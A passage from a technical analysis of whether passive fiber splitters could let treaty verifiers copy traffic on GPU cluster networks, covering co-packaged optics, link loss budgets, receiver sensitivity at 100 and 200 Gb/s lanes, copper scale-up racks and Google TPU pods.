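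Each layer of switches adds one cable per GPU, as Lambda's switch counts confirm. For 10,368 GPUs, Lambda lists 216 switches, which have 31,104 ports in total. The GPUs use 10,368 of those ports, and 10,368 cables between switches connect the other 20,736 in pairs, so the network has two cables per GPU. For 41,472 GPUs, which need a third layer, Lambda lists 1,440 switches, and the same calculation gives three cables per GPU.

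A cluster of 131,072 GPUs would need 393,216 cables with three layers of switches and 262,144 with two, a third fewer. All the savings come from halving the number of cables between switches. The number of switch ports per GPU falls from five to three, a factor of 1.7. This matches NVIDIA's claim that its multi-plane networks need 1.7 times fewer switches, which suggests that removing a layer accounts for the whole claimed reduction.

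Operators also need fewer patch panels. Each link removed eliminates its patch panel sockets, and the internal shuffle replaces some of the external panels and fan-out cables that operators would otherwise need. A verifier therefore has fewer cables to watch, but also fewer places where the fiber path can already be opened.

A flatter network still needs one 800 Gb/s server cable per GPU. These cables are the most important for interception because every packet that travels between servers over the scale-out network crosses them. Flattening also doesn't require co-packaging, since the pluggable Q3400 has as many ports as the co-packaged Q3450 and an operator can build the same two-layer network with it.

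### How far the rollout has got

NVIDIA announced both product lines in March 2025. It promised the InfiniBand switch for later that year and the Ethernet switches for 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Debuts Spectrum-X and Quantum-X Photonics Switches*. In a later account of the technology, NVIDIA moved the InfiniBand switch to early 2026. In November 2025, it named Lambda, the cloud company CoreWeave and the Texas Advanced Computing Center as the InfiniBand switch's first customers.

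Lambda (2026) announced in March 2026 that the Q3450's product line would connect more than 10,000 GPUs in one of its data centers. Its unboxing post, from around the start of June, describes engineering samples, and Converge Digest's *Lambda Evaluates NVIDIA Quantum-X Photonics CPO Switch* (2026) calls the work an evaluation, though some accounts treat the post as marking the deployment. A copy of NVIDIA's manual from September 2026 still lists the Q3450 as a prototype.

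By July 2026, NVIDIA was shipping Spectrum-X co-packaged switches to selected partners and Broadcom was still shipping Bailly in limited quantities, according to TrendForce, a market researcher cited in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. In August, StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* reported that the Ethernet switches had entered full production. Its photographs show two of them in a rack, with dense bundles of yellow fiber fanning out from both sides of each chassis.

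Lambda announced the first large deployment on November 16, 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, reports that Lambda had connected more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec with 144-port co-packaged switches, and that the cluster now runs customers' production work. In Lambda's benchmarks, the switches matched the throughput of pluggable optics, and latency was 3.8% lower within a rack and 10.1% lower across a pod, the largest grouping tested. The median temperature of the optics was 36°C, against 51°C for pluggable modules.

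In January 2026, Patel and colleagues forecast that 10,000 to 15,000 co-packaged switches would ship that year. NVIDIA names CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as first adopters of its co-packaged Ethernet switches but hasn't published unit counts, so only a rough comparison is possible. By Lambda's figures, the Quebec site's cluster of 10,368 GPUs takes 216 switches, about 2% of the low end of the forecast. The forecast looks too high unless Spectrum-X shipments jumped after August, which is possible.

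Operators hesitate partly because the savings are small. Patel and colleagues estimate that co-packaged optics would lower the total cost of a three-layer cluster by 3%, or by 7% if the operator also flattened the network to two layers. In exchange, the operator can no longer buy modules from competing suppliers and has to trust optics that a technician can't replace from the front of the switch.

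### Meta's reliability test

The best public evidence on that second worry comes from Meta, which ran 15 Bailly switches in a laboratory and presented the results at ECOC 2025, an optical communication conference. Meta measured time in port-hours, each equal to one 400 Gb/s port running for an hour. It also recorded how close the error correction came to its limit of 15 damaged groups per block, beyond which the block is lost.

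Over the first 1.05 million port-hours, Meta saw no failed links or lost blocks. Only one block had more than 10 damaged groups. In the longer run Meta presented at the conference, the first lost blocks appeared after 4 million port-hours. Meta put the mean time between failures at 2.6 million hours for the co-packaged ports and 0.5 to 1 million hours for comparable pluggable modules.

The test was smaller than those totals suggest. A Bailly switch has 128 ports of 400 Gb/s, so 15 switches collect 1,920 port-hours every hour. Patel and colleagues point out that 15 million port-hours therefore amount to about 325 days of running 15 switches. If the figure of 2.6 million hours comes from that run, it is based on roughly six failures. The test supports the view that co-packaged optics fail less often than modules, but a ratio based on six failures could easily be off by a factor of two. It is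 also weak evidence about NVIDIA's engines, which use a different modulator and twice the lane speed. NVIDIA claims its own switches are 10 to 15 times more reliable.

Patel and colleagues cite a rate of only 0.06% for failures in co-packaged optics that technicians cannot repair, but each one takes out 64 ports of 800 Gb/s. When a pluggable module fails, a technician unplugs one cable, and each visit is a chance to route a fiber around a splitter. Co-packaged optics should make these visits rarer. But when a Q3450 has to come out of the rack, the technician unplugs up to 144 cables at once, and the verifier has to check that every one goes back through its tap.

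## Can a passive splitter still copy the light on these links?

Co-packaged and linear-drive switches both send their light through a cable that a verifier can reach. A splitter on that cable works only if it leaves enough light for the link's receiver and diverts enough to the capture device. At 100 Gb/s per lane, a link can meet both conditions, and a tap supplier has come close to demonstrating this in a bench test with conventional modules. At 200 Gb/s per lane, the speed of NVIDIA's co-packaged switches, most links can probably spare some light, but a splitter that diverts only a small share gives the capture device less than an ordinary receiver needs.

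### How much light the link can spare

Manufacturers describe a splitter by its ratio. A 90/10 splitter keeps 90% of the light on the live leg, the output that continues to the normal receiver, and sends 10% down the monitor leg to the capture device. The loss on the live leg is:

loss in dB = -10 × log10(share of light kept) + excess loss + splice loss

Excess loss is light lost inside the splitter, and splice loss occurs where a technician fuses the splitter's fibers into the cable. nacicankaya assumes up to 0.2 dB of excess loss for a good splitter and 0.05 dB at each of two splices. A 90/10 splitter also takes 0.46 dB from the main path by sending 10% of the light to the copy, so the total loss is up to 0.76 dB.

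Suppose a single-mode link is 100 meters long and can lose up to 3.0 dB, the usual limit for 500-meter modules. At 0.4 dB per kilometer, the fiber loses only 0.04 dB. Most of the loss comes from matings, the points where two connectors meet, which typically lose 0.35 dB each. A cable that runs straight from one module to the other has two matings and loses 0.74 dB in total. A route through two patch panels has four matings and loses 1.44 dB. The margins below are the 3.0 dB limit minus these losses.

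| Splitter | Loss on the live leg | Margin, two matings | Margin, four matings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 dB | 2.26 dB | 1.56 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.52 dB | 1.74 dB (feasible) | 1.04 dB (marginal) |
| 90/10 | 0.76 dB | 1.50 dB (feasible) | 0.80 dB (marginal) |
| 50/50 | 3.31 dB | -1.05 dB (infeasible) | -1.75 dB (infeasible) |

The verdicts use nacicankaya's own thresholds, under which a tap is feasible if at least 1.5 dB remains, marginal from 0.5 dB, and infeasible below that. The note's summary lists 90/10 and 95/5 splits as feasible on single-mode links with either kind of cabling. But by these thresholds, the links through patch panels are only marginal, and the 90/10 splitter on the direct cable is barely feasible.

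Small changes to the assumptions move links across these thresholds. Connectors reflect a little light back, and strong reflections reduce the loss a link can tolerate. For a 400 Gb/s link with strong reflections, nacicankaya gives a limit of 2.7 dB instead of 3.0 dB. If the limit fell to 2.5 dB, a 90/10 splitter on the route with patch panels would leave 0.30 dB, which is infeasible.

The splitter may also come in a cassette with connectors, which is easier to install than fused fibers. Fitting the cassette at a patch panel replaces one mating with two. This adds 0.35 dB of loss but removes the 0.10 dB from splices, so the margin with a 90/10 splitter falls from 0.80 to 0.55 dB. A link that already has all six connectors allowed by NVIDIA's rules has 0.86 dB of margin without a splitter and 0.10 dB with a 90/10 one.

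Passive splitters are harder to use on multimode fiber than on single-mode. nacicankaya finds that they work on multimode only at a 95/5 split and only on direct cables, and knows of no optical amplifier for its 850-nanometer light that suits fast PAM4 signals. The move to 200 Gb/s lanes pushes operators toward single-mode fiber, so it helps the verifier in this one respect. Links that send light both ways down a single fiber are harder to split, and they occur mainly between accelerators.

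### How much light reaches the capture device

Engineers state the strength of a PAM4 signal in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. They usually measure its optical modulation amplitude, the gap between its brightest and dimmest levels. In typical modules this is within about half a decibel of the average power, so the two figures are roughly comparable.

nacicankaya takes 0 to 3 dBm as the usual launch power per lane. A 90/10 splitter's monitor leg loses 10 dB because it carries a tenth of the light, and another 0.3 dB in the splitter and splices. It therefore delivers -10.3 to -7.3 dBm, or roughly 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts.

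A receiver's sensitivity is the weakest signal it can read with few enough errors for error correction to repair. The best figures nacicankaya found for receivers with ordinary photodiodes come from research chips. Chen and colleagues reached -9.7 dBm in 2024 at 56 GBaud (billions of symbols per second), and Declercq and colleagues reached -4.8 dBm in 2025 at 112 GBaud.

The note mislabels these speeds as "400G per lane" and "800G per lane", which are the rates of whole four-lane ports. PAM4 carries two bits per symbol, so a 56 GBaud lane runs at 112 Gb/s and delivers about 100 Gb/s of data after error-correction overhead. Likewise, 112 GBaud corresponds to a 200 Gb/s lane. *802.3dj D3.0 Comment Resolution* (Issenhuth, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides by the editors of the coming Ethernet standard, uses a line rate of 212.5 Gb/s for such a lane, or about 106 GBaud. The poorer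 sensitivity therefore applies to switches that operators already run, not to a future lane four times as fast.

| Splitter | Light on the monitor leg | At 100 Gb/s per lane (needs -9.7 dBm) | At 200 Gb/s per lane (needs -4.8 dBm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | -3.3 to -0.3 dBm | 6.4 to 9.4 dB to spare | 1.5 to 4.5 dB to spare |
| 90/10 | -10.3 to -7.3 dBm | 0.6 dB short to 2.4 dB to spare | 5.5 to 2.5 dB short |
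| 95/5 | -13.3 to -10.3 dBm | 3.6 to 0.6 dB short | 8.5 to 5.5 dB short |

At 100 Gb/s per lane, a 90/10 split is enough unless the transmitter is near the weak end of the range. nacicankaya's result is 0.3 dB more favorable, apparently because it leaves out the excess and splice losses. At 200 Gb/s per lane, no transmitter in the range is strong enough. Aeonlighting's *1.6T OSFP 2×DR4 Transceiver Module Data Sheet* lists a wider range for a module with 200 Gb/s lanes, up to 4.2 dBm, but even a transmitter at that maximum would deliver 1.3 dB too little through a 90/10 splitter.

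Part of the problem, according to slides published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is that a faster receiver has to accept a wider band of frequencies, which lets in more noise. Doubling the bandwidth would by itself reduce sensitivity by about 1.5 dB. The research chips differ by 4.9 dB, so the faster electronics must also be noisier or distort more.

The verifier could divert more light, but to deliver -4.8 dBm from a launch power of 0 dBm, the splitter would have to send about 35% of the light to the monitor leg. That would leave 0.06 dB of the 3.0 dB budget on the direct cable in the worked example, and would put the route with patch panels 0.64 dB over budget. With a weak transmitter and an ordinary photodiode, hardly any split satisfies both receivers at this speed.

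Production receivers do no better than the research chip. Engineers at the module maker TeraHop tested 86 eight-lane, 1.6 Tb/s modules at three temperatures, for more than 2,000 measurements. *Refine the Rx Sensitivity/Tx OMA for DR/FR4-500/FR4* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the receivers beat the draft Ethernet standard's sensitivity limit by about 2.1 dB. That limit is about -1.9 dBm for the somewhat distorted test signals they used, so nearly all the receivers should work at -4.0 dBm. If a verifier built a capture device from such a module, the 10% side of a 90/10 split of a 0 dBm signal would give it about 6 dB too little light.

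The same measurements are encouraging for the live leg, because the 2.1 dB of margin comes on top of the 3 dB that the link is already allowed to lose. But no standard guarantees that margin, and manufacturers would like to use it. He and colleagues propose lowering both the minimum launch power and the sensitivity limit by 0.6 dB, because strong transmitters account for much of a module's cost and power draw. The permitted cable loss would stay the same, but the weakest transmitters would be weaker, so the monitor leg would get 0.6 dB less light and the normal receiver would have 0.6 dB less in reserve.

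### What is public about the new designs

The 3.0 dB in the worked example comes from conventional modules. Whether a passive splitter works with the new designs depends on how much light leaves the port and how much loss the cable is allowed.

| Link | Launch power per lane | Permitted fiber loss |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Ethernet standard, 200 Gb/s per lane, 500 m | At least -0.1 dBm (modulation amplitude) | 3 dB, or as little as 2.5 dB with strong reflections |
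| LPO, 100 Gb/s per lane | -2.9 to 4 dBm average (Skylane Optics) | 3 dB (EdgeOptic) or 4 dB (Skylane Optics) |
| LPO, 200 Gb/s per lane | Not public | 3 dB (Semtech's target) |
| NVIDIA co-packaged ports | Not public | Not public |
| Broadcom co-packaged ports | Not public | Not public |

The draft standard sets a total power budget of 6.7 dB for a 500-meter link. Only 3 dB of that is for loss in the cable, and the rest allows for distorted signals and reflections. In May 2026, Issenhuth and colleagues presented a proposal to raise the total to 7.2 dB, but the extra 0.5 dB would all go to the allowance for imperfect signals, leaving nothing more for a splitter.

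These limits could still change. The IEEE P802.3dj Task Force (2026), which is writing the standard, resolved 487 comments this spring, and D'Ambrosia (2026) reported the results of another ballot in August. The draft's two-kilometer version leaves 1.0 dB more between launch power and receiver sensitivity than the 500-meter version, so a buyer planning for taps could choose it to make room for a 90/10 splitter.

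For LPO links, the permitted loss is a less reliable guide to whether a splitter will work, because the host chip also has to correct errors from the rest of the path. Each decibel lost in the splitter reduces the margin available to compensate for a poor circuit board.

In the slides *Architectural Trends in Optical Interconnects for the AI Scale-Up Fabric*, Dell engineer Alavirad (2026) describes the system vendor as guaranteeing such a link by selling the switch, optics and network card as one bundle. He warns that standards alone may not be enough. A splitter would come from outside the bundle, so the verifier would presumably need the vendor to test it.

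Alavirad also expects LPO to arrive first in the server's network card, with conventional modules at the switch. On such a link, only the light from the server is sent without passing through a DSP, so only that direction might need a better capture receiver.

The best evidence for co-packaged switches is indirect. NVIDIA lists pluggable transceivers rated for 500 meters as compatible with its co-packaged ports. Those transceivers could hardly work unless the ports sent enough light for a standard receiver, probably after the usual 3 dB of cable loss. This inference applies to links to servers and to switches that use pluggable transceivers. It may not apply to links between two co-packaged switches, because NVIDIA controls both ends and could run them with less light.

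A passive splitter may have less light to work with on these links, because each laser has to feed four lanes and the modulated light loses some power in the ribbon and cassette on its way to the front panel. The power leaving the panel also depends on the strength of the lasers, which NVIDIA has not published.

According to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026), the co-packaged ports on Broadcom's switch kept their error rate below one wrong bit in 10 million before correction in Meta's laboratory test, against a limit of about 2.4 in 10,000. If noise in the receiver's electronics were the only cause of errors, a port would need about 1.8 dB more light than the minimum to do that well. This is more than twice what a 90/10 splitter takes, which hints that these links could tolerate one. The calculation is rough, and it applies to 100 Gb/s lanes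 over laboratory cables that may have lost less light than those in a real data hall.

### Bench tests with splitters

The splitter results above are all calculated. The most relevant measurements come from the fiber manufacturer Corning, which sells splitter cassettes. Its February 2024 white paper, *Optical power strength loss?*, reports tests of 13 conventional 400 Gb/s modules with 100 Gb/s lanes. Engineers put a 50/50 splitter in each link, used fiber half as long as the module's rated reach, and added attenuation until the errors passed the limit. The links lost 4.0 to 7.0 dB to the splitter and fiber, and all of them still worked. They could have lost another 4.3 to 9.1 dB before failing.

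By the worked example, those 50/50 splits should have been infeasible, but the 3 dB is what is guaranteed for the worst transmitter paired with the worst receiver. In the figures Corning quotes for the 500-meter module type, the weakest permitted transmitter sends -2.9 dBm and the receiver has to work at -5.9 dBm, a difference of 3.0 dB. Corning's paper instead subtracts the receiver's limit from the strongest permitted transmitter's output and gets 9.9 dB, which no buyer can count on. Most real pairs fall in between, so "infeasible" in the table above is better read as "not guaranteed".

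A 50/50 splitter gives both legs about the same light, so if the normal receiver had several decibels to spare, the same model of module on the monitor leg should have had them too. In one setup, a receiver ran without errors at -11.0 dBm, about 5 dB below its specification. Judging by that result, an off-the-shelf module might read even a 90/10 copy from a weak transmitter, which would arrive at -10.3 dBm. But that was a single sample, and the paper does not make clear whether the engineers counted errors before or after correction.

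Corning has an interest in the outcome and tested a handful of modules, presumably new ones in good condition. It warns that real links pass through more connectors, some of which lose 0.6 dB each. The modules all had DSPs, which LPO and co-packaged ports lack, and their lanes ran at half the speed of those in NVIDIA's co-packaged switches.

No comparable test at 200 Gb/s per lane, or on any co-packaged port, appears to be public. nacicankaya thanks the engineering firm Amodo Design for technical feedback and for "getting involved with their own research" on taps, but Amodo has not published any bench results. Someone who owns a Q3450 could run the test without much difficulty by putting a splitter in one of its cables, attenuating each leg in turn, and recording the attenuation at which errors exceed the limit.

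### Received power in Meta's data centers

A bench test uses clean connectors and a few good modules, but a cluster has hundreds of thousands of cables, and whether adding a splitter causes trouble depends on the weakest ones. *Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters* (John, He and colleagues) describes how Meta tracks its optical modules from first samples through years of service. Meta does this because accelerators in a training run depend on one another, so one failed link can delay the whole job.

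nacicankaya reports the figures that matter here. For one representative type of module, Meta plotted the lowest power each receiver saw over a day. The value marked P1, presumably the first percentile, was -3.42 dBm, and the tail of the distribution ran below -8 dBm. The worst links therefore received at least 4.6 dB less light than a link at the first percentile, which is already a poor one. That gap is six times the loss of a 90/10 splitter.

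An average margin is a poor guide to a population like this, because even a small tail can contain many links. A cluster of 131,072 GPUs with two layers of switches has 262,144 cables, so if 1% were in such a tail, that would be about 2,600 links. Some of them would have no room for even a 95/5 splitter. nacicankaya concludes that 0.5 dB of extra loss would measurably raise the failure rate across a fleet, especially as lasers weaken with age. This seems likely, but it's an inference, because Meta didn't install splitters and its distribution alone can't show how many links would fail with them.

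Margin also changes over time. Cisco's *The Critical Role of High-Quality Optics in AI Networks* warns that temperature shifts in AI racks can reduce it and cause errors. In pluggable modules, dust drifting through the light's path can interrupt a link, and a splitter cassette adds another connector where dust can settle. Profitap's *Optical Budget & Split Ratios in Fiber Network Monitoring*, a guide by another seller of taps, adds a safety margin for aging and unforeseen losses to the total fiber, connector, splice and tap losses.

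A verifier would do better to survey each link before choosing its splitter than to use one splitting ratio everywhere. Much of the data already exists, because modern modules can report the quality of the incoming light, the error rate before correction and the age of the laser, as Nowell and Roberts describe. Some of the links in Meta's tail may only have dirty connectors, and cleaning them would restore several decibels. But the module reports come from the prover's equipment, and a prover who wanted to keep a link untapped could claim that it had no light to spare. The verifier should check such claims with its own power meter.

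### Recovering a faint copy

The simplest remedy for a weak monitor leg is a more sensitive detector. In an avalanche photodiode, each electron freed by the light knocks loose several more, which amplifies the signal before it reaches the noisy electronics. nacicankaya puts the gain at 5 to 8 dB. Long-distance 400 Gb/s modules with lanes of about 53 GBaud already use these diodes and work down to -12.1 dBm. At 100 Gb/s per lane, that sensitivity would leave 1.8 dB to spare on a 90/10 split of the weakest signal in the example. A 95/5 split would be 1.2 dB short for the weakest transmitters and have 1.8 dB to spare for the strongest.

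If the same gain held at 200 Gb/s per lane, sensitivity would improve from -4.8 dBm to between -9.8 and -12.8 dBm. The 10% copy of a 0 dBm signal from a 90/10 splitter would then be between 0.5 dB too weak and 2.5 dB stronger than the receiver needs, which is close enough to be worth testing. But the products nacicankaya cites all run at 53 to 56 GBaud. An avalanche takes time to build up, so a diode fast enough for twice that symbol rate will probably give less gain.

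An optical amplifier strengthens the light before it reaches the detector. It can be a length of bismuth-doped glass fiber energized by a second laser, or a small semiconductor chip. Either could in principle make up a shortfall of 5 or 6 dB. But amplifiers add noise and strengthen any noise already in the signal, and PAM4's four levels leave little room for it. nacicankaya thinks amplification is probably indispensable at this speed, but lists as an open question whether the signal would remain clean enough afterward.

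The cost is hundreds to thousands of dollars for each link the verifier reads at once. The note cites an estimate of $9.3 billion for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, or about $46,500 per GPU. With one network cable per GPU, a $1,000 amplifier on every cable would add about 2% to the cluster's cost.

Sampling would be much cheaper. An optical switch could connect one of 256 monitor fibers at a time to a shared amplifier and receiver, which nacicankaya estimates would cost about $25,000 for a group of 256 GPUs, or 0.2% of the group's cost. The optical switch would also lose some light, which the monitor-leg figures above don't include. On a Q3450, it would have to connect four fibers at once to capture everything a port sends in one direction.

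Profitap sells a more drastic remedy, a powered tap that regenerates the signal to make up for the loss from the split. The live link then depends on the tap's electronics and power supply. The prover also has a new reason to worry, because a powered device in the path could alter traffic, for example to corrupt a training run, which a passive splitter can't do.

The prover also controls its transmitters' launch power. If a link has 2 dB more power than it needs, the prover could cut launch power by 2 dB without losing traffic, which might make the copy on the monitor leg unreadable. The verifier could detect this with a power meter on the monitor leg, which measures the light without decoding it.

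## Will optical links between accelerators expose traffic that copper now hides?

The splitter calculations so far apply to links between servers and racks, which are mostly fiber. The scale-up network inside a rack usually runs on copper, where a passive splitter does not work. Several companies now plan optical scale-up links, but NVIDIA's plans mostly put the new fiber between racks and keep the copper inside them, so they would give a verifier little access to the traffic that copper hides today.

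Rojas reports that the co-packaged switches in Lambda's Quebec cluster connect racks of 72 GPUs. A verifier with a splitter on every fiber there would see the traffic between the roughly 144 racks, but none of the traffic on the copper inside them.

### Why racks use copper

Optical scale-up links for one 72-GPU Blackwell rack would take 1,296 modules running at 800 Gb/s, nine per GPU and as many again at the switches, and would draw about 21 kilowatts. Patel and colleagues add that the modules would slow the links and might not fit on the front of the compute trays. Copper avoids these problems within its reach of about two meters.

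NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, doubles the bandwidth per GPU and still uses only copper for scale-up. In March 2026, NVIDIA said it was on track to ship in the second half of the year. The back of the rack holds 5,000 copper cables totaling more than two miles in length.

Joining a second wire to a copper lane would weaken a signal that has little strength to spare, and the junction would reflect part of it back as interference. Rubin makes copying harder still, because each channel carries 224 Gb/s in both directions at once. The chip at each end can subtract its own outgoing signal from what it receives, but a probe in the middle would pick up both signals combined, with neither available to subtract. In practice, a verifier would need a modified retimer or switch chip.

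Copper is also replacing some scale-out fiber. NVIDIA's new MGX ETL rack can hold up to 256 Rubin GPUs in eight-GPU servers, and its copper spine carries Ethernet. In most clusters, such servers connect to their first switch over fiber. In the MGX ETL rack, that switch is in the same rack as the servers, and only traffic to other racks leaves through optical modules. NVIDIA is first using the design for racks of ordinary processors and storage, so it hides little accelerator traffic for now.

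### How much work fits in one rack

According to nacicankaya, DeepSeek spread each copy of its V3 and R1 models over 18 servers for the stage that generates answers. With eight 80 GB GPUs per server, that is about 11.5 TB of GPU memory, less than the 13.5 TB in one rack of NVIDIA's GB200 generation. An operator could probably move the same job into a single rack, and the activations that crossed between servers would then stay on copper. Prompts, answers and model files would still cross the frontend and storage networks, where a verifier could tap them.

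Training a large model from scratch is more demanding. nacicankaya writes that NVIDIA's planned NVL576 could train a model now considered "frontier" in a single rack, but shows no calculation. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains that in 2025 NVL576 meant one rack with 144 GPU packages of four chips each. NVIDIA has since given the name to a system of eight racks with 576 packages.

A rough calculation suggests the claim is too strong. NVIDIA gives a total of 60 exaflops, or 6 × 10^19 operations per second, for a Vera Rubin installation with 1,152 GPUs. That is about 3.75 exaflops per 72-GPU rack, presumably at low precision. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. If a rack sustained a quarter of its peak speed, it would take:

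3.8 × 10^25 / (0.25 × 3.75 × 10^18) ≈ 4.1 × 10^7 seconds, or about 470 days

A rack with 144 packages, each twice as fast, would take about four months. Today's frontier models presumably needed far more computation than Llama 3.1 405B. A single rack can therefore hide serving, fine-tuning and the training of smaller models, but a frontier training run confined to one rack would take years.

### NVIDIA's plans for optical scale-up

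NVIDIA offers three sizes of scale-up group for Rubin Ultra, a chip due in 2027. NVL72 and NVL144 each fit in one rack and use only copper. NVL576 joins eight racks of 72 GPUs, with copper inside the racks and optical links between them. NVIDIA has built a working prototype, Polyphe, from GB200 hardware. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, a review of the company's March announcements, report that Polyphe uses pluggable modules. They expect NVL576 itself to use co-packaged optics instead, but only in small volumes for testing.

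The following generation, Feynman, is meant to reach 1,152 GPUs by joining eight racks of a new type called Kyber. Sources disagree on how much copper will remain. NVIDIA's technical description mentions optical links between racks, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told financial analysts that the system would be "all CPO". Patel and colleagues expect copper to stay inside the racks because of the cost, reliability and manufacturing difficulty of optics, though they warn that the plan could easily change. NVIDIA (2026) describes Kyber as supporting both copper and co-packaged optics for scale-up, which fits either account.

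Kyber's schedule is also in dispute. In July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would arrive more than a year late, in 2028 (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). The reported cause is trouble with the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the parts of the rack (James, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026). NVIDIA denied the delay and said its roadmap had not changed (TechNews, *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認*, 2026). A delay would postpone the doubling of the largest single-rack copper group from 72 to 144 GPUs.

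In October 2026, NVIDIA showed a prototype that would shorten the electrical path further by putting the optical engine on the interposer, the slab of silicon that carries the processors. Rojas (2026), in *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers*, reports that the design is for servers after 2028.

### Demonstrations and a shared standard

Other companies have shown designs in which fiber runs directly from each accelerator. Marvell, which makes networking chips, describes a "conceptualized" compute tray with four accelerators and 102.4 Tb/s of bandwidth. The tray has 1,152 fibers, of which 1,024 appear to carry data and the rest presumably bring in laser light. The description is undated but cites a forecast from May 2025.

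Ayar Labs, which makes optical engines, and the server manufacturer Wiwynn presented a full rack design in March 2026. *Building A Production-Ready Optically Connected Rack For AI Scale-Up* (Aggarwal and Chang) describes groups of 1,024 accelerators, with 64 in each of 16 racks. Optical links join accelerators both within and between racks. This is a reference design for customers to adapt, and no customer has announced a cluster that uses it.

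On March 12, 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI founded a group to specify optical scale-up links. OCI MSA's *Optical Scale-up Consortium Established to Create an Open Specification for AI Infrastructure* says that the Optical Compute Interconnect (OCI) will let accelerators and switches from different companies share one optical interface. The optics can be pluggable, on the circuit board or co-packaged. A detailed version 1.0 of the specification had appeared by early May.

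| System | Links inside the rack | Links between racks in the group | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Copper | None | Product, due in the second half of 2026 |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra NVL144 | Copper | None | Planned for 2027; reported delay to 2028, which NVIDIA denies |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra NVL576 | Copper | Fiber | Planned; working prototype |
| NVIDIA Feynman NVL1152 | Disputed | Fiber | Planned |
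| Marvell tray | Fiber from each accelerator | Not specified | Demonstration |
| Ayar Labs and Wiwynn rack | Fiber | Fiber | Demonstration, March 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | Fiber | Fiber | Product |
| Google TPU pod | Mostly copper | Fiber | In use at Google |

李 (2026), in *花旗Computex观察*, reports that the bank Citi sees the industry working toward large-scale production of the new co-packaged systems between 2028 and 2030. Patel and colleagues expect Amazon to be among the early users, with its Trainium 4 accelerator.

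### What a splitter would face on the new fiber

The first version of OCI is in some ways easier to tap than today's fast links. According to Converge Digest's *OCI MSA Defines Silicon-Centric Optical PHY for AI Scale-Up*, it sends four colors of light in each direction, each carrying about 53 billion symbols a second at only two brightness levels. One splitter copies all four colors and so captures 200 Gb/s. With two levels instead of PAM4's four, the gap between neighboring levels is three times as large for the same amount of light. In theory, the receiver could work with 4.8 dB less light (10 × log10 3). However, designers may use that advantage to fit weaker lasers, in which case the copy would be no easier to read.

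The second version will carry 400 Gb/s in each direction on the same fiber. An ordinary splitter's single monitor output receives light traveling in only one direction. A four-port splitter has a second monitor output on the other side, which receives light going the opposite way. It takes no more light from the link than an ordinary splitter, though reflections from nearby connectors could contaminate the copies.

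Fiber counts are a bigger obstacle. A Rubin Ultra GPU has 14.4 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth in each direction, which would take 36 fibers with the second version of OCI. An 800 Gb/s scale-out port with one lane per fiber takes eight. For all 576 GPUs in an NVL576 to send at full speed between racks, 20,736 fibers would have to connect the racks to the second layer of switches. OCI's roadmap extends to 3.2 Tb/s per fiber, which would cut the count to nine per GPU but quadruple the data a capture device has to read from each fiber.

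The Ayar Labs design has eight optical engines per accelerator and 32 fibers per engine, or 256 fibers per accelerator. With 1,024 accelerators, it would have 262,144 fiber connections, as many as there are cables in a two-layer scale-out network for 131,072 GPUs. The optical switch that nacicankaya proposes for sampling 256 monitor fibers would serve 256 GPUs on an ordinary scale-out network, but only one accelerator here. At an estimated $25,000 each, one sampler per accelerator would cost more than half the per-GPU cost of the entire data center in the Colossus example. To spend less, a verifier would have to share each sampler among many more fibers, which would greatly reduce the chance of catching any particular transfer.

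The verifier would also have to interpret the bits, because OCI standardizes the optical signal but the data inside could still follow a company's own format, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, although it backs OCI, plans to use the same optical hardware in its InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink switches. If so, NVLink fiber may carry the same 200 Gb/s PAM4 lanes as the Q3450, and a splitter test on a Q3450 would also help predict how a splitter would perform on NVLink fiber.

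Encryption could make the copied traffic useless. nacicankaya notes that NVIDIA is moving toward encrypting NVLink traffic with keys that even the data center's operator cannot access. In that case, the prover could not hand over the keys even if a treaty required it. Google's, Amazon's and AMD's accelerators do not encrypt their equivalent links.

### Google's TPU pods

Google already uses optical scale-up links at large scale. Chips within a block called a cube connect mostly over copper, and fiber joins the cubes into a pod. The fibers run to optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fiber to another without converting it to an electrical signal. A circulator at each end of a fiber separates outgoing light from incoming light, so one fiber can carry both directions at the same wavelength and Google needs half as many switches.

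nacicankaya considers these links especially unfriendly to passive taps. The circuit switches already use up much of the loss that a link can tolerate, and a tap would need its own circulators, which lose still more light, to separate the two directions. The four-port splitter described above might remove the need for extra circulators, but it would not recover the light lost in the circuit switches. Nobody appears to have published a test of either approach on a TPU link.

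Replacing the two-way modules with conventional ones would make tapping easier, but Google would then need twice as many circuit switches. nacicankaya suggests that faster modules could offset this by carrying the same traffic over fewer links.

The circuit switches also let Google change which cubes a fiber connects without moving a cable, so a verifier who had inspected the cabling would still not know which chips were communicating. A splitter between the cube and the circuit switch would be safer, because it would always copy traffic from the same cube.

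The size of a pod is as much of a problem as its optics. A pod can contain more than 9,000 TPUs, which nacicankaya judges enough to train a frontier model. If a verifier tapped only the links between pods, none of the traffic from a training run inside one pod would cross a tap.

### Would a verifier be better off?

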